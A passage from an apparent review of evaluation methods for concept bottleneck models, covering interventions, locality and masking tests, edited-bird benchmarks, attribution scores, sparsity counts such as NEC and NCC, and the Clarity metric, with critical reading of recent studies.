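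Both kinds of test benefit from a control, because a large enough change to the concept layer may alter predictions whatever the concepts mean. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting concept values raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%, fixing 41% of the wrong predictions and changing fewer than 3% of the right ones. As a control, the researchers shuffled which concept label went with which unit in the concept layer, while keeping the number of positive concepts per image and the overall frequency of concepts the same. They concluded that the improvement depended on each unit matching its named concept.

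Evaluators can also change concepts that have no labels. In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) studied a video CBM with automatically generated concepts. When they set the four most influential concepts to zero, the prediction stayed the same for only 2.8% of videos in one dataset and 14.2% in another. Removing four random concepts left more than 90% of predictions unchanged. The predictions depended on the influential concepts, but such deletions cannot show that those concepts match their names.

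The same study used hand-chosen edits to try to correct the model's predictions for 30 misclassified videos. Changing up to four concepts throughout a video corrected 80% of the errors on the first dataset and 83% on the second. In every case, the correct class was already among the model's five highest-scoring answers, so these errors were relatively easy to fix.

### Concept integrity and responsiveness

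Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, looked for a property inside the encoder that would go with a strong response to interventions. Their encoders are convolutional networks, which contain many filters that each respond to some visual pattern. The concept integrity score measures how neatly these filters divide among the concepts:

1. Average each filter's response over each image, and find the size of its correlation with every concept label.
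2. Sort the filters into 16 groups, so that filters with similar responses are together.
3. Find each group's dominant concept. Divide each filter's correlation with that concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept, then average within each group and across groups. This is the *group coherence*.
4. For each concept, find the share of its relevant filters that are in its main group, and average over the concepts. This is the *concept coverage*.
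5. Multiply coherence by coverage and take the square root.

For example, if a filter has a correlation of 0.3 with its group's dominant concept, "black wings", and 0.4 with "black tail", it contributes 0.75 to the coherence. If ten filters are relevant to "black wings" and six of them are in its main group, the coverage of that concept is 0.6.

Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a CBM with an additional training penalty, which makes filters more similar within groups and less similar across them. The results on CUB were:

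| Model | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity score | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% |
| CBM with grouped filters | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% |

The CEM has the highest accuracies and the lowest integrity, so the score measures something that accuracy does not. The researchers also report that models with higher integrity respond more to changed concept values. The CBM with grouped filters gained more accuracy than the CEM from correct values and lost more from wrong ones. The researchers saw similar patterns on a dataset of animals and one of celebrity faces.

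Their other results weaken this link. The grouped CBM had a higher integrity score than the ordinary CBM but did not gain quite as much from correct values. If integrity determined responsiveness, the ordinary CBM should have responded least on the celebrity faces, where its score of 0.341 was the lowest of the three models.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the grouped CBM may respond more because its bottleneck has a larger capacity, rather than because less information bypasses the concepts. They reply that a larger capacity would not have made wrong values cause a larger drop. This reply does not establish that less information bypasses the concepts, because the CEM also differs in what it passes to the label predictor. Its vectors carry information from the image whichever way an expert sets the concept, and that alone could weaken its response to both correct and wrong values.

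The researchers describe the finding as a non-causal association that concerns responsiveness rather than leakage. Each result comes from a single training run. The score also depends on the number of groups. For the grouped CBM on CUB, it was 0.693 with 8 groups and 0.383 with 64, so scores are comparable only when the number of groups is the same.

### Removing the route around the concepts

In hybrid CBMs and CEMs, information can travel from the image to the label predictor without passing through the concept values. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call such a route a sidechannel and measure how much the predictions depend on it. Their sidechannel independence score takes three steps:

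1. Run the model normally on each test image.
2. Replace the sidechannel's output with something that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training data, and run the label predictor again.
3. Calculate the share of images for which the two predictions agree.

In a CEM, the second step fixes the vectors *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ for every concept, so only the concept predictions can still tell the label predictor anything about the image. A score of 1 means that removing the sidechannel never changes the answer, right or wrong. The uncertainty is easy to calculate. With 1,000 test images, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. (The paper gives 2 points, but its own formula gives 4.)

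Debot and Marra tested five designs on celebrity photographs and on an addition task. In the addition task, each input shows two handwritten digits, the concepts identify the digits, and the answer is their sum, so the concepts are complete. Models trained only for accuracy still had low scores, including designs that could have calculated the sum from the concepts alone.

The researchers then added a training penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the sidechannel. On the addition task, designs with a neural label predictor could now be highly accurate while making little use of the sidechannel. Designs with an effectively linear label predictor could be accurate or independent of the sidechannel, but not both, because a linear predictor cannot compute the sum from the digit concepts.

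In a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity was young, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed sidechannel units, whereas with it, large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

Models trained with the penalty also responded more to corrected concepts, as expected if they relied on their concepts more. But a strong response to corrections does not imply that a model relies little on its sidechannel, because a model can rely heavily on both its concepts and its sidechannel. Its intervention curve may then rise steeply while its independence score is low.

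A low score may partly reflect the substitute value. The average of many vectors can be unlike any vector the label predictor was trained on, and this alone could change the prediction. The models trained with the penalty have an advantage in the comparison because they learned their substitute values during training.

The score also accounts only for information that bypasses the concept values. Debot and Marra passed each concept on as 0 or 1 to keep leakage out of the values themselves. An ordinary soft CBM has no sidechannel to remove, so it would automatically score a perfect 1. That includes the 3dshapes model whose accuracy fell to 32.6% when it received the true concepts.

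## Changing the input to test whether a concept responds to its own evidence

Interventions test whether the prediction depends on the "black wings" value. To test whether the concept encoder bases that value on the wings, an evaluator has to change the photograph. Covering or recolouring the wings should change the value, but changing the tail or the background should not. Researchers call a concept grounded when its predicted value depends on the part of the input that shows the concept.

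An encoder can have high concept accuracy without responding to each concept's own evidence. For example, if nearly every bird with black wings also has a black tail, an encoder can predict black wings correctly by responding only to the tail.

### Three measures of locality

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept. An encoder respects locality if nothing outside this region affects the concept's value. The paper proposes three measures, each averaged over the concepts.

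Locality leakage measures the worst case. A search procedure leaves the concept's region alone and looks for the change to the other pixels that moves the concept's value furthest:

locality leakage = average over *j* of max |*g*ⱼ(*x*′) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|

Here *x*′ can be any image that matches *x* inside the region of concept *j*. If editing pixels outside the wings can change the prediction for "black wings" from 0.9 to 0.1, the score for that concept is 0.8. Although this score is called "leakage", it measures sensitivity to pixels, not the excess information that the term otherwise refers to.

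Locality masking covers part of the image with a plain patch and measures how much a concept's value changes. The change is the relevant score when the patch covers the concept's own region, and the irrelevant score when it covers another concept's region. A grounded concept has a high relevant score and a low irrelevant one. For example, if "black wings" has a value of 0.9, which falls to 0.5 with the wings covered and to 0.8 with the tail covered, its relevant score is 0.4 and its irrelevant score is 0.1.

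Locality intervention uses only real images. For each image, it finds another with the same concept label but the most different predicted value, and records the difference between the two predictions. However, the two images also differ inside the concept's region. An encoder that infers wing colour from the tail could get a perfect score of 0 on any dataset in which wings and tails always match, so the test images need to include birds whose wings and tails differ.

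### Accurate encoders with poor locality

Raman and colleagues first used simple images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts record the shape at each position, which is independent of the shapes at the other positions. Convolutional encoders with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept and task accuracy. Yet they all had locality leakage of at least 0.4, and those with seven layers had leakage above 0.9.

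Depth seemed to matter more than size, because the seven-layer encoders still scored 1.0 with the number of parameters held constant. In fully connected networks, however, greater depth did not increase locality leakage. Weight decay and adversarial training, two common ways to make networks more stable, could not lower the score below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

For real photographs, the researchers used masks on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. They tested an ordinary CBM, a CEM and a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept by a distribution over vectors. Each cell below gives the relevant score and then the irrelevant one:

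| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | CEM | Probabilistic CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.384 / 0.329 |
| CUB | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.008 / 0.007 |
| COCO | 0.144 / 0.095 | 0.024 / 0.020 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On CUB, covering a concept's own body part had almost the same effect as covering a different one. In one example, the value of "tail colour" stayed the same after a patch hid the tail. The concept values of the CEM and the probabilistic CBM barely changed under either kind of patch. Their relevant scores on CUB are as low as their irrelevant scores, so the low irrelevant scores don't indicate good grounding.

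Raman and colleagues recommend these two designs partly because their locality leakage scores on the triangles and squares data, 0.724 and 0.635, were lower than the ordinary CBM's 1.000. But the ordinary CBM had better masking scores on the same data. It responded almost ten times as strongly to the right object as to another one, while the other two models responded almost equally to both.

The CUB labels help to explain the results for birds. Because of the majority vote, even hidden tails have a colour label, and an encoder can match it only by using other parts of the photograph. Correlated concepts have a similar effect. The researchers prove that an encoder can predict a concept from other concepts alone with an error of at most

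α + (1 − β)^*s*

Here *s* is the number of clues from other concepts. Each clue is available at least a fraction β of the time and, when available, is wrong at most a fraction α of the time. With five clues, each available half the time and wrong 5% of the time when available, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. So an encoder could be about 92% accurate on "black tail" without using the tail. The proof assumes the clues are independent, which bird features are not, so the exact figure is only illustrative.

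More varied training data should make such shortcuts less reliable. The locality intervention score fell when the researchers included a larger share of the concept combinations in the training data. With half of the combinations, the score was 0.06 on the eight-object images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

### Clean impurity scores do not imply locality

Raman and colleagues also calculated two impurity scores on the images with two objects, using encoders of different depths. These scores measure how much learned concepts predict about other concepts beyond what their true labels would. The oracle impurity score was between 0.05 and 0.10, and the niche impurity score was between 0.41 and 0.47, where values near 0.5 indicate no impurity. Both scores suggested little impurity at every depth, although locality leakage differed widely between encoders with three and seven layers.

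The scores disagree because impurity scores only compare predicted concepts with true labels on unaltered images. On those images, the encoders predicted every concept correctly and the true shapes were independent, so there was little impurity to detect. The other object's influence appeared only when its pixels were changed.

Conversely, a concept can respect locality perfectly and still leak the species. This happens if the encoder that gives crows and ravens different "black wings" values responds only to how glossy the wings are.

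### Whether altered images are a fair test

Alshami and colleagues avoided locality measures based on altered images because the alterations can introduce artifacts. A black rectangle over a bird's wings is unlike anything in the training data, so a concept's value may change because of the rectangle itself and not because the wings are hidden.

Raman and colleagues tried to address this problem with two checks. On CUB, filling patches with the average training value gave a similar pattern to filling them with black. When they penalised the search procedure for large changes to the image, it still found images close to the original with locality leakage near 1.

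Even with that second check, high locality leakage may reflect a general weakness of neural networks rather than reliance on the wrong object, because small, carefully chosen changes to the input can alter the output of many networks. The results on triangles and squares support this explanation. The seven-layer CBM had the maximum locality leakage of 1.000, but covering a different object changed its concept values by only 0.052 on average. Locality leakage therefore measures the effect of the worst possible change, and masking is a better guide to the effect of ordinary changes.

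The masking results are more reliable because they include a control. If the patch itself causes a response, it should do so wherever it is placed, so taking the difference between the relevant and irrelevant scores removes much of that effect. On CUB the difference was only 0.006, so hiding the right body part added almost nothing to the response, even if most of that response was an artifact.

### Swapping one attribute of a bird

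Realistic edits are another way to avoid unnatural patches. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images for *SUB*, each showing a bird with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. The images cover 33 CUB species and 768 combinations of species and new attribute.

Image generators often ignore such requests and draw a normal Blue Jay. The researchers worked around this in four steps:

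1. Generate two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown.
2. In the early stages, average the generator's updates wherever the two are similar, which pulls the Blue Jay towards the requested crown. Then gradually let the images develop separately, and discard the second one.
3. Make 500 images of each combination and use a vision-language model to select the 50 that show the new attribute most clearly.
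4. Have people check a sample for every attribute, and remove unreliable attributes and combinations.

A CBM trained on ordinary CUB photographs then predicts the concepts in these images. The detection rate, S⁺, is how often it predicts the inserted attribute. The rejection rate, S⁻, is how often it correctly leaves out the attribute that the edit removed. Bader and colleagues could test the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts:

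| Model | Detected the inserted attribute | Rejected the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Both columns are necessary because the separate networks almost always predicted "absent", which gave them a perfect rejection rate but a detection rate near zero.

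Bader and colleagues describe all the detection rates as worse than chance, which they take to be 50%. This baseline is questionable because most concepts are absent from most birds, so random guesses matching these frequencies would rarely be "present". Comparing predictions within each model is more informative. The independent CBM predicted the inserted attribute in 41% of images and the removed one in 48%, so it was more likely to predict the species' usual colour than the colour in the image.

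The researchers suggest that the models recognise the species and then reproduce its memorised list of concepts. Training on each photograph's original labels instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem. The independent CBM then detected only 32.8% of inserted attributes, though it rejected 73.6% of removed ones. Vision-language models, which many CBMs without concept labels rely on, also performed poorly. The best one picked the inserted attribute 46.8% of the time when choosing from a group such as crown colours, compared with 9.3% for guessing.

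Alshami and colleagues repeated the test on their six supervised models. All six detected the visible attribute in 28% to 34% of images but predicted the removed one more often, in 39% to 50%. Five of the six had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs. The minimal CBM's detection rate varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

For most of the models, giving concept supervision more weight in training raised detection and lowered rejection. Answering "present" more often would have the same effect, so a gain in one rate alone is not evidence of better grounding. The CEM rejected 87% of removed attributes in one study and 52% in the other.

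These images are more natural than masked photographs, but they are still synthetic, and an edit can change more than the intended attribute. Human checkers recognised the original bird in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, but in more than 90% for only 10 species. Bader and colleagues argue that recognising the original bird matters little as long as the new attribute is visible. It matters more when testing whether models memorise species, because an image that no longer resembles a Blue Jay cannot be used to check whether a model reproduces the Blue Jay's concepts. Testing the same CBMs on unedited synthetic birds would show how much of the failure comes from the artificial style.

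### The energy pointing game

Evaluators can avoid altering the image altogether by using an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept's value. The energy pointing game (EPG) measures how much of the positive contribution lies inside the outlined region of the concept:

EPG = positive attribution inside the region / positive attribution in the whole image

Suppose the attributions for "black wings" add up to 2 on the wings, 5 on the rest of the bird, 1 on the branch and −3 on the sky. The score includes only the positive values, so it is 2 / (2 + 5 + 1) = 0.25. It would be 1 if all the positive attribution were on the wings.

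Alshami and colleagues compared three attribution methods. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the sensitivity of the output to that pixel. Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse map with a pixel-level one. The table gives the range across the six models, along with the average share of the image that a part occupies, calculated from the sizes the researchers list for the training images:

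| Dataset | Average part size | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | not listed | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

If a map spread attribution evenly over the image, its EPG would equal the part's share of the image area, so that share serves as a baseline. On PartImageNet, most scores are 1.5 to 3 times this baseline. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient score barely above it, so their maps provide almost no evidence that the concepts depend on their own parts.

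However, a low score can result from Grad-CAM's coarse resolution even when the encoder is good. With the network and image size used here, Grad-CAM normally produces a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell covers about 2% of the image. An eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3% of the image on average, so even a map with all its attribution in the right cell would score only about 0.15.

The higher CUB scores should also be read with caution, because the sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for CUB are those of whole-bird outlines, not of body parts. If the scores use those outlines, a model could score well on "black wings" with attribution anywhere on the bird.

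The choice of method changes which model scores best. On CUB, the minimal CBM had the lowest score of the six models with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but tied for the highest with Input × Gradient. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient, which would be 1 if they ordered the models identically, was 0.54 on PartImageNet, −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. These correlations are imprecise because there are only six models, but they give little reason to rank models by EPG from a single method.

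### Consistent evidence can be consistently wrong

Alshami and colleagues also introduced a measure that needs concept labels but no outlines. Supervised semantic coherence tests whether a concept's attribution maps highlight similar things in different images:

1. Take all the images in which the concept is truly present, and make an attribution map for each.
2. Describe every location in each image by a vector from DINOv2, a network that gives similar vectors to similar-looking content.
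3. Average the vectors in each image, giving more weight to locations with more positive attribution.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of images, and take the mean.

If the maps for "black wings" highlight wings in one photograph, a beak in another and a branch in a third, the averages will differ and coherence will be low. Coherence will be high if the maps always highlight the beak or always cover the whole bird, although the evidence is wrong in both cases. The score therefore measures only consistency, and checking whether the evidence is correct requires comparing the maps with the concept's actual location.

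The six models scored 46% to 52% on CUB, 42% to 45% on PartImageNet and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suspect that the maps often cover the whole object or a wide area around the part, which would explain moderate coherence alongside low EPG scores. The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the same score for randomly chosen regions, because any two regions from photographs of birds are likely to have something in common.

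### Robustness to wider changes

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how changes throughout an image affect the final prediction. It makes two kinds of change using an image generator with its own concept layer. A geometric perturbation adds noise to the generator's internal code, which varies the image continuously. A semantic perturbation flips a chosen number of the generator's concepts, such as a wing colour, before the generator draws the image.

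They compared an ordinary network with a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained. The test images were generated birds on which both models initially agreed. The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose predicted species changed:

| Change to the generated bird | Average number of generator concepts changed | Flip rate, ordinary network | Flip rate, CBM |
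|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, size 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise, size 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise, size 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| One concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM changed its answer slightly more often in every row, but only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The concept layer therefore did not make predictions more stable, and the evidence that it made them less stable is weak.

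A changed prediction may be correct, since a bird with different wings may really resemble another species. The result with the smallest noise is more worrying, because that noise changed less than half a concept on average but still altered more than a quarter of predictions. However, the generator tracked only 15 concepts, so the noise may also have changed other features.

The results also depend on the task. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes such as cars and dogs, even flipping five concepts changed fewer than 1% of predictions. When the researchers added five classes similar to the original ones, the strongest noise changed 12.8% of the ordinary network's predictions, compared with 0.02% before. On the generated birds, the CBM was more robust than the ordinary network to deliberate attacks on the generator's internal code, but less robust to attacks on the generator's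 concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the CBM's whole set of concept values moved after each change. This distance tracked the prediction flips more consistently than the number of flipped generator concepts did. But the distance cannot establish grounding because it combines the changes in all the concepts. After an edit to the wings, a CBM that changed its value for "red belly" could have the same distance as one that changed its value for "black wings".

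## Counting the concepts behind a prediction

Even when every concept responds to its own evidence, a person may be unable to check a prediction that combines too many concepts. Suppose the five largest contributions to a linear label predictor's score for "crow" add up to 3, and each of the other 107 concepts contributes −0.04. The small contributions add up to −4.28, so the total is −1.28. A list of the top five concepts would appear to support "crow", even though the 112 contributions together lower its score.

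In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested how much such short lists leave out. For each CUB species, they kept the five largest weights, set the others to zero and checked whether the model's predictions changed. In three earlier designs with no limit on the number of weights, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed. In their own model, trained to use about five concepts per species, 0.12% changed. The test ranks concepts by weight rather than by their contribution to the prediction for a particular image, so it may overstate how much is left out by explanations that choose the top five separately for each image.

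### Few active concepts or few non-zero weights

Designers can shorten the sum by limiting how many concepts are active (have a non-zero value) in each image or how many have a non-zero weight for each class.

Having few weights per class helps most with understanding the model as a whole. If "crow" has only five non-zero weights, the same five concepts explain every crow, including one whose wings are hidden. Having few active concepts per image helps most with checking a single prediction, because the explanation can change from photograph to photograph. But "crow" may then have weights on all 112 concepts, which leaves a long list to read for someone who wants to know how the model recognises crows in general.

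### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues measure the second kind of sparsity with the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

A bird model that uses all 22,400 of its weights has an NEC of 112. At an NEC of 5, it would have 1,000 non-zero weights. The researchers recommend comparing models at the same NEC, and they report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and averaged over six levels from 5 to 30.

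Readability is only one reason for the limit. Earlier experiments had found that randomly chosen concepts could approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones when the set was large, and Srivastava and colleagues proved why. Suppose an image network describes each photograph by *d* numbers, and an untrained concept layer turns these into *k* random weighted sums. A linear label predictor that sees only the sums can imitate any linear classifier trained on the original numbers, with an expected squared error of at most

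λ · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*w*‖²

Here *w* is the list of weights in the classifier being imitated, and λ is the largest variance of the image features in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when *k* equals *d*, because the label predictor can then recover everything the image network computed, whatever the concepts are called. In the same way, three different weighted sums of three numbers are enough to work out the numbers.

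A low NEC prevents this by limiting each class to a few of the sums. The table compares an untrained random layer with two trained models. The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) is a widely used design that takes its concepts from a language model, and VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label where such concepts appear.

| Dataset and image network | NEC | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
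| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), CLIP | 5 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | average of 5 to 30 | 77.5% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| CUB, CLIP | 5 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, CLIP | average of 5 to 30 | 40.1% | 52.7% | 66.0% |
| CUB, network trained on birds | 5 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| CUB, network trained on birds | average of 5 to 30 | 73.4% | 69.1% | 75.8% |

Lowering the NEC reduces the random layer's accuracy in every case, as intended. But with the bird-trained network, the random layer still reached 69% accuracy at an NEC of 5, 15 points above LF-CBM. That network's features already separate the species well, so even a few random mixtures of them are informative. An accuracy at NEC 5 means little without a random layer's accuracy on the same image network for comparison.

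### The linearity problem

The proof also explains how random strings of letters could give over 85% accuracy on the 100-class version of ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. Two linear steps amount to one because multiplying the image features by the encoder's matrix *W*₁ and then by the label predictor's matrix *W*₂ is the same as multiplying once by *W*₂*W*₁. The list held 2,500 strings, more than the image network's 2,048 features, so in principle the two steps can lose no information from the features.

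They address this by giving the concept encoder a hidden layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping relevant concepts for random ones then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, whereas it had made almost no difference in the linear version. The results also varied more between training runs.

The ReLU is a weaker remedy than Tapli and colleagues suggest when they write that it forces predictions to pass through the concept space. The steps from the hidden layer to the concepts and from the concepts to the answer are both still linear, so they combine into a single linear step. The label predictor now works from hidden units trained to predict the concept scores, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. This doesn't show that the label predictor uses each concept for its meaning, and accuracy with random concepts remained far above the 1%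 expected from guessing.

The ReLU also reduces accuracy somewhat. The researchers recovered part of the loss by training the label predictor to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, which raised accuracy on the 100-class dataset from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. They acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage, which is a sensible caution because the training encourages the model to reproduce the outputs of a classifier that has no concepts.

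### Random words and one or two concepts

In the table above, VLG-CBM's accuracy on the bird-trained network hardly depends on the number of concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) explained this by showing that VLG-CBM doesn't need meaningful concepts to predict accurately. They replaced its bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and trained it as usual. It still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

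The cause was how VLG-CBM labels its training images. To save computation, it assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for the concept only in images of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the crow class, only crows can have a positive label for it, and learning "bird pizza" is nearly the same as learning "crow". Limiting the number of concepts cannot help, because one such concept is enough to identify the species. The random layer in the original study could not reveal this flaw because it skipped the labelling step, so a random-concept test needs to send the random words through the whole pipeline.

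When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts. Real concepts now did slightly better than random ones when the model could use only a few, but leakage was substantial when it could use more. Their own design, which names and relabels patterns found inside a trained network, was more accurate than its random-word version when predictions used three to five concepts, but about equally accurate at ten or more. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

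*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a related control, in which the researchers shuffle the concepts and measure the remaining accuracy. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage, while LF-CBM leaked strongly because its label predictor could identify the class from the exact concept scores.

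### Counting contributions instead of weights

NEC has another drawback when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. That may be too few if a class varies a lot, as pineapples do in ImageNet, where some are peeled and others are growing in a field. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts separately for each decision:

1. Multiply each concept's value by its weight for a class, and ignore the sign.
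2. Add the contributions from largest to smallest until they make up 95% of the total.
3. Record how many concepts this took, and average over all images and classes.

The result is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). In one of their examples, a photograph of a Great Grey Shrike, the five largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", then 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23. If the other concepts contributed nothing, the first three make up 94% of the total and the first four 97%, so the count is four. Ignoring the signs matters because many positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel out in the total.

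On a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, their model could use 47 different concepts and reached 72.8% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% accuracy at an NEC of 5. If the threshold is 100% instead of 95%, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept value is exactly zero.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Both counts depend on the size of weights or contributions. A more direct approach is to remove concepts and see how quickly the model fails. Alshami and colleagues do this in five steps:

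1. For each species, set one concept at a time to zero and record how much the score of the true species changes on average.
2. Rank the concepts by the size of this change.
3. For the deletion curve, set the concepts to zero one after another, starting with the most influential, and record the accuracy each time.
4. For the insertion curve, start with every concept at zero and restore them in the same order.
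5. Calculate the area under each accuracy curve.

Unlike an intervention curve, this needs no true concept values. A small deletion area means that accuracy collapses after a few deletions, and a large insertion area means that a few concepts restore it. (These areas have nothing to do with ROC AUC.) The results on CUB were:

| Model | Task accuracy | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
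| Ordinary CBM | 70% | 0.097 | 0.742 |
| CEM | 73% | 0.465 | 0.708 |
| Minimal CBM | 74% | 0.114 | 0.785 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 72% | 0.088 | 0.719 |
| Two stochastic CBMs | 73% | 0.071–0.074 | 0.726–0.738 |

If each model's accuracy stayed at its full level up to some point and then dropped to zero, the ordinary CBM would fail after losing 14% of its concepts and the CEM after losing 64%. Alshami and colleagues conclude that the CEM spreads the information it relies on over many concepts. This is plausible, because any of its 112 concept vectors, each with 16 numbers, may carry information about the species.

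However, part of the gap probably comes from using zero as the masking value. In a hard CBM, zero means "absent", so deleting "black wings" from a crow marks its wings as not black, while deleting "red belly" changes nothing because that value is already zero. Only about a tenth of the CUB concepts are present in a typical bird. Once those are deleted, the label predictor receives the same all-zero input for every bird, so the deletion area has to be small. Much the same is true of a soft CBM whose values are close to 0 or 1.

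In a CEM, absent concepts also have vectors, so there are 112 contributions to delete instead of about a dozen. A vector of zeros doesn't mean "absent" either, since it generally matches neither *v*⁺ nor *v*⁻. In the minimal CBM, present concepts have a target value of 3 and absent ones −3, so zero is halfway between them. Masking with zeros therefore gives one model false information about the bird but only removes information from another. Alshami and colleagues list the dependence on masking as a limitation. Repeating the test with each concept's average training value would show how much of the gap remains.

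The areas also depend on the starting accuracy. On PartImageNet, the three hard models have deletion areas of about 0.01, largely because they are only 9% or 10% accurate with every concept in place. The insertion areas have a different problem. The ordinary CBM's area of 0.742 is higher than its accuracy with all concepts restored, so it must be more accurate with some of them missing. This is probably because the ranking is specific to the true species, so the order in which concepts are restored reveals information about that species.

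Deleting concepts can nevertheless correct a misleading count of active concepts. Alshami and colleagues tested three models built on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an image with many units but keep most of them inactive. On CUB, two of these models, DN-CBM and CFM, had 615 and 95 active concepts per image, respectively. DN-CBM's accuracy collapsed after a few deletions, while CFM's declined gradually, so DN-CBM depended on fewer concepts even though more were active.

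### Clarity

None of these measures checks whether the few concepts in an explanation are true of the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities for that purpose. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image, precision is the share of active concepts that the labels confirm, and accuracy is the usual task accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

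Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Suppose a model has a sparsity of 0.9, a precision of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.8. Clarity, the harmonic mean of the three, is 3 / (1.11 + 3.33 + 1.25), or about 0.53. The ordinary average would be 0.67. The harmonic mean is lower because the weakest component affects it most. Raising sparsity to 1 would increase Clarity only to 0.54, but raising precision to 0.6 would increase it to 0.74.

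Panousis and Marcos tested models on all 312 CUB attributes, using the labels of each individual photograph. Some models took their concept scores from CLIP without any training on the attributes, and others from a predictor trained on the attribute labels. Each model also learned which concepts to switch off for each image, through a penalty on their number (ℓ0), a penalty on their total size (ℓ1) or a learned probability for each concept (Bernoulli). Three of the results were:

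| Concept scores and method | Active concepts per image | Precision | Task accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ℓ0 | 51 | 0.153 | 83.2% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, ℓ1 | 8 | 0.175 | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| Trained predictor, Bernoulli | 11 | 0.538 | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model's explanations of the bird were mostly false. CLIP's scores identified the attributes barely better than chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.565, yet they supported 83% accuracy on the species. The second model's explanations were short but just as wrong. Its ordinary concept accuracy was still 88.2%, close to the third model's 90.2%, because this measure counts the many absent concepts that both models leave out as correct.

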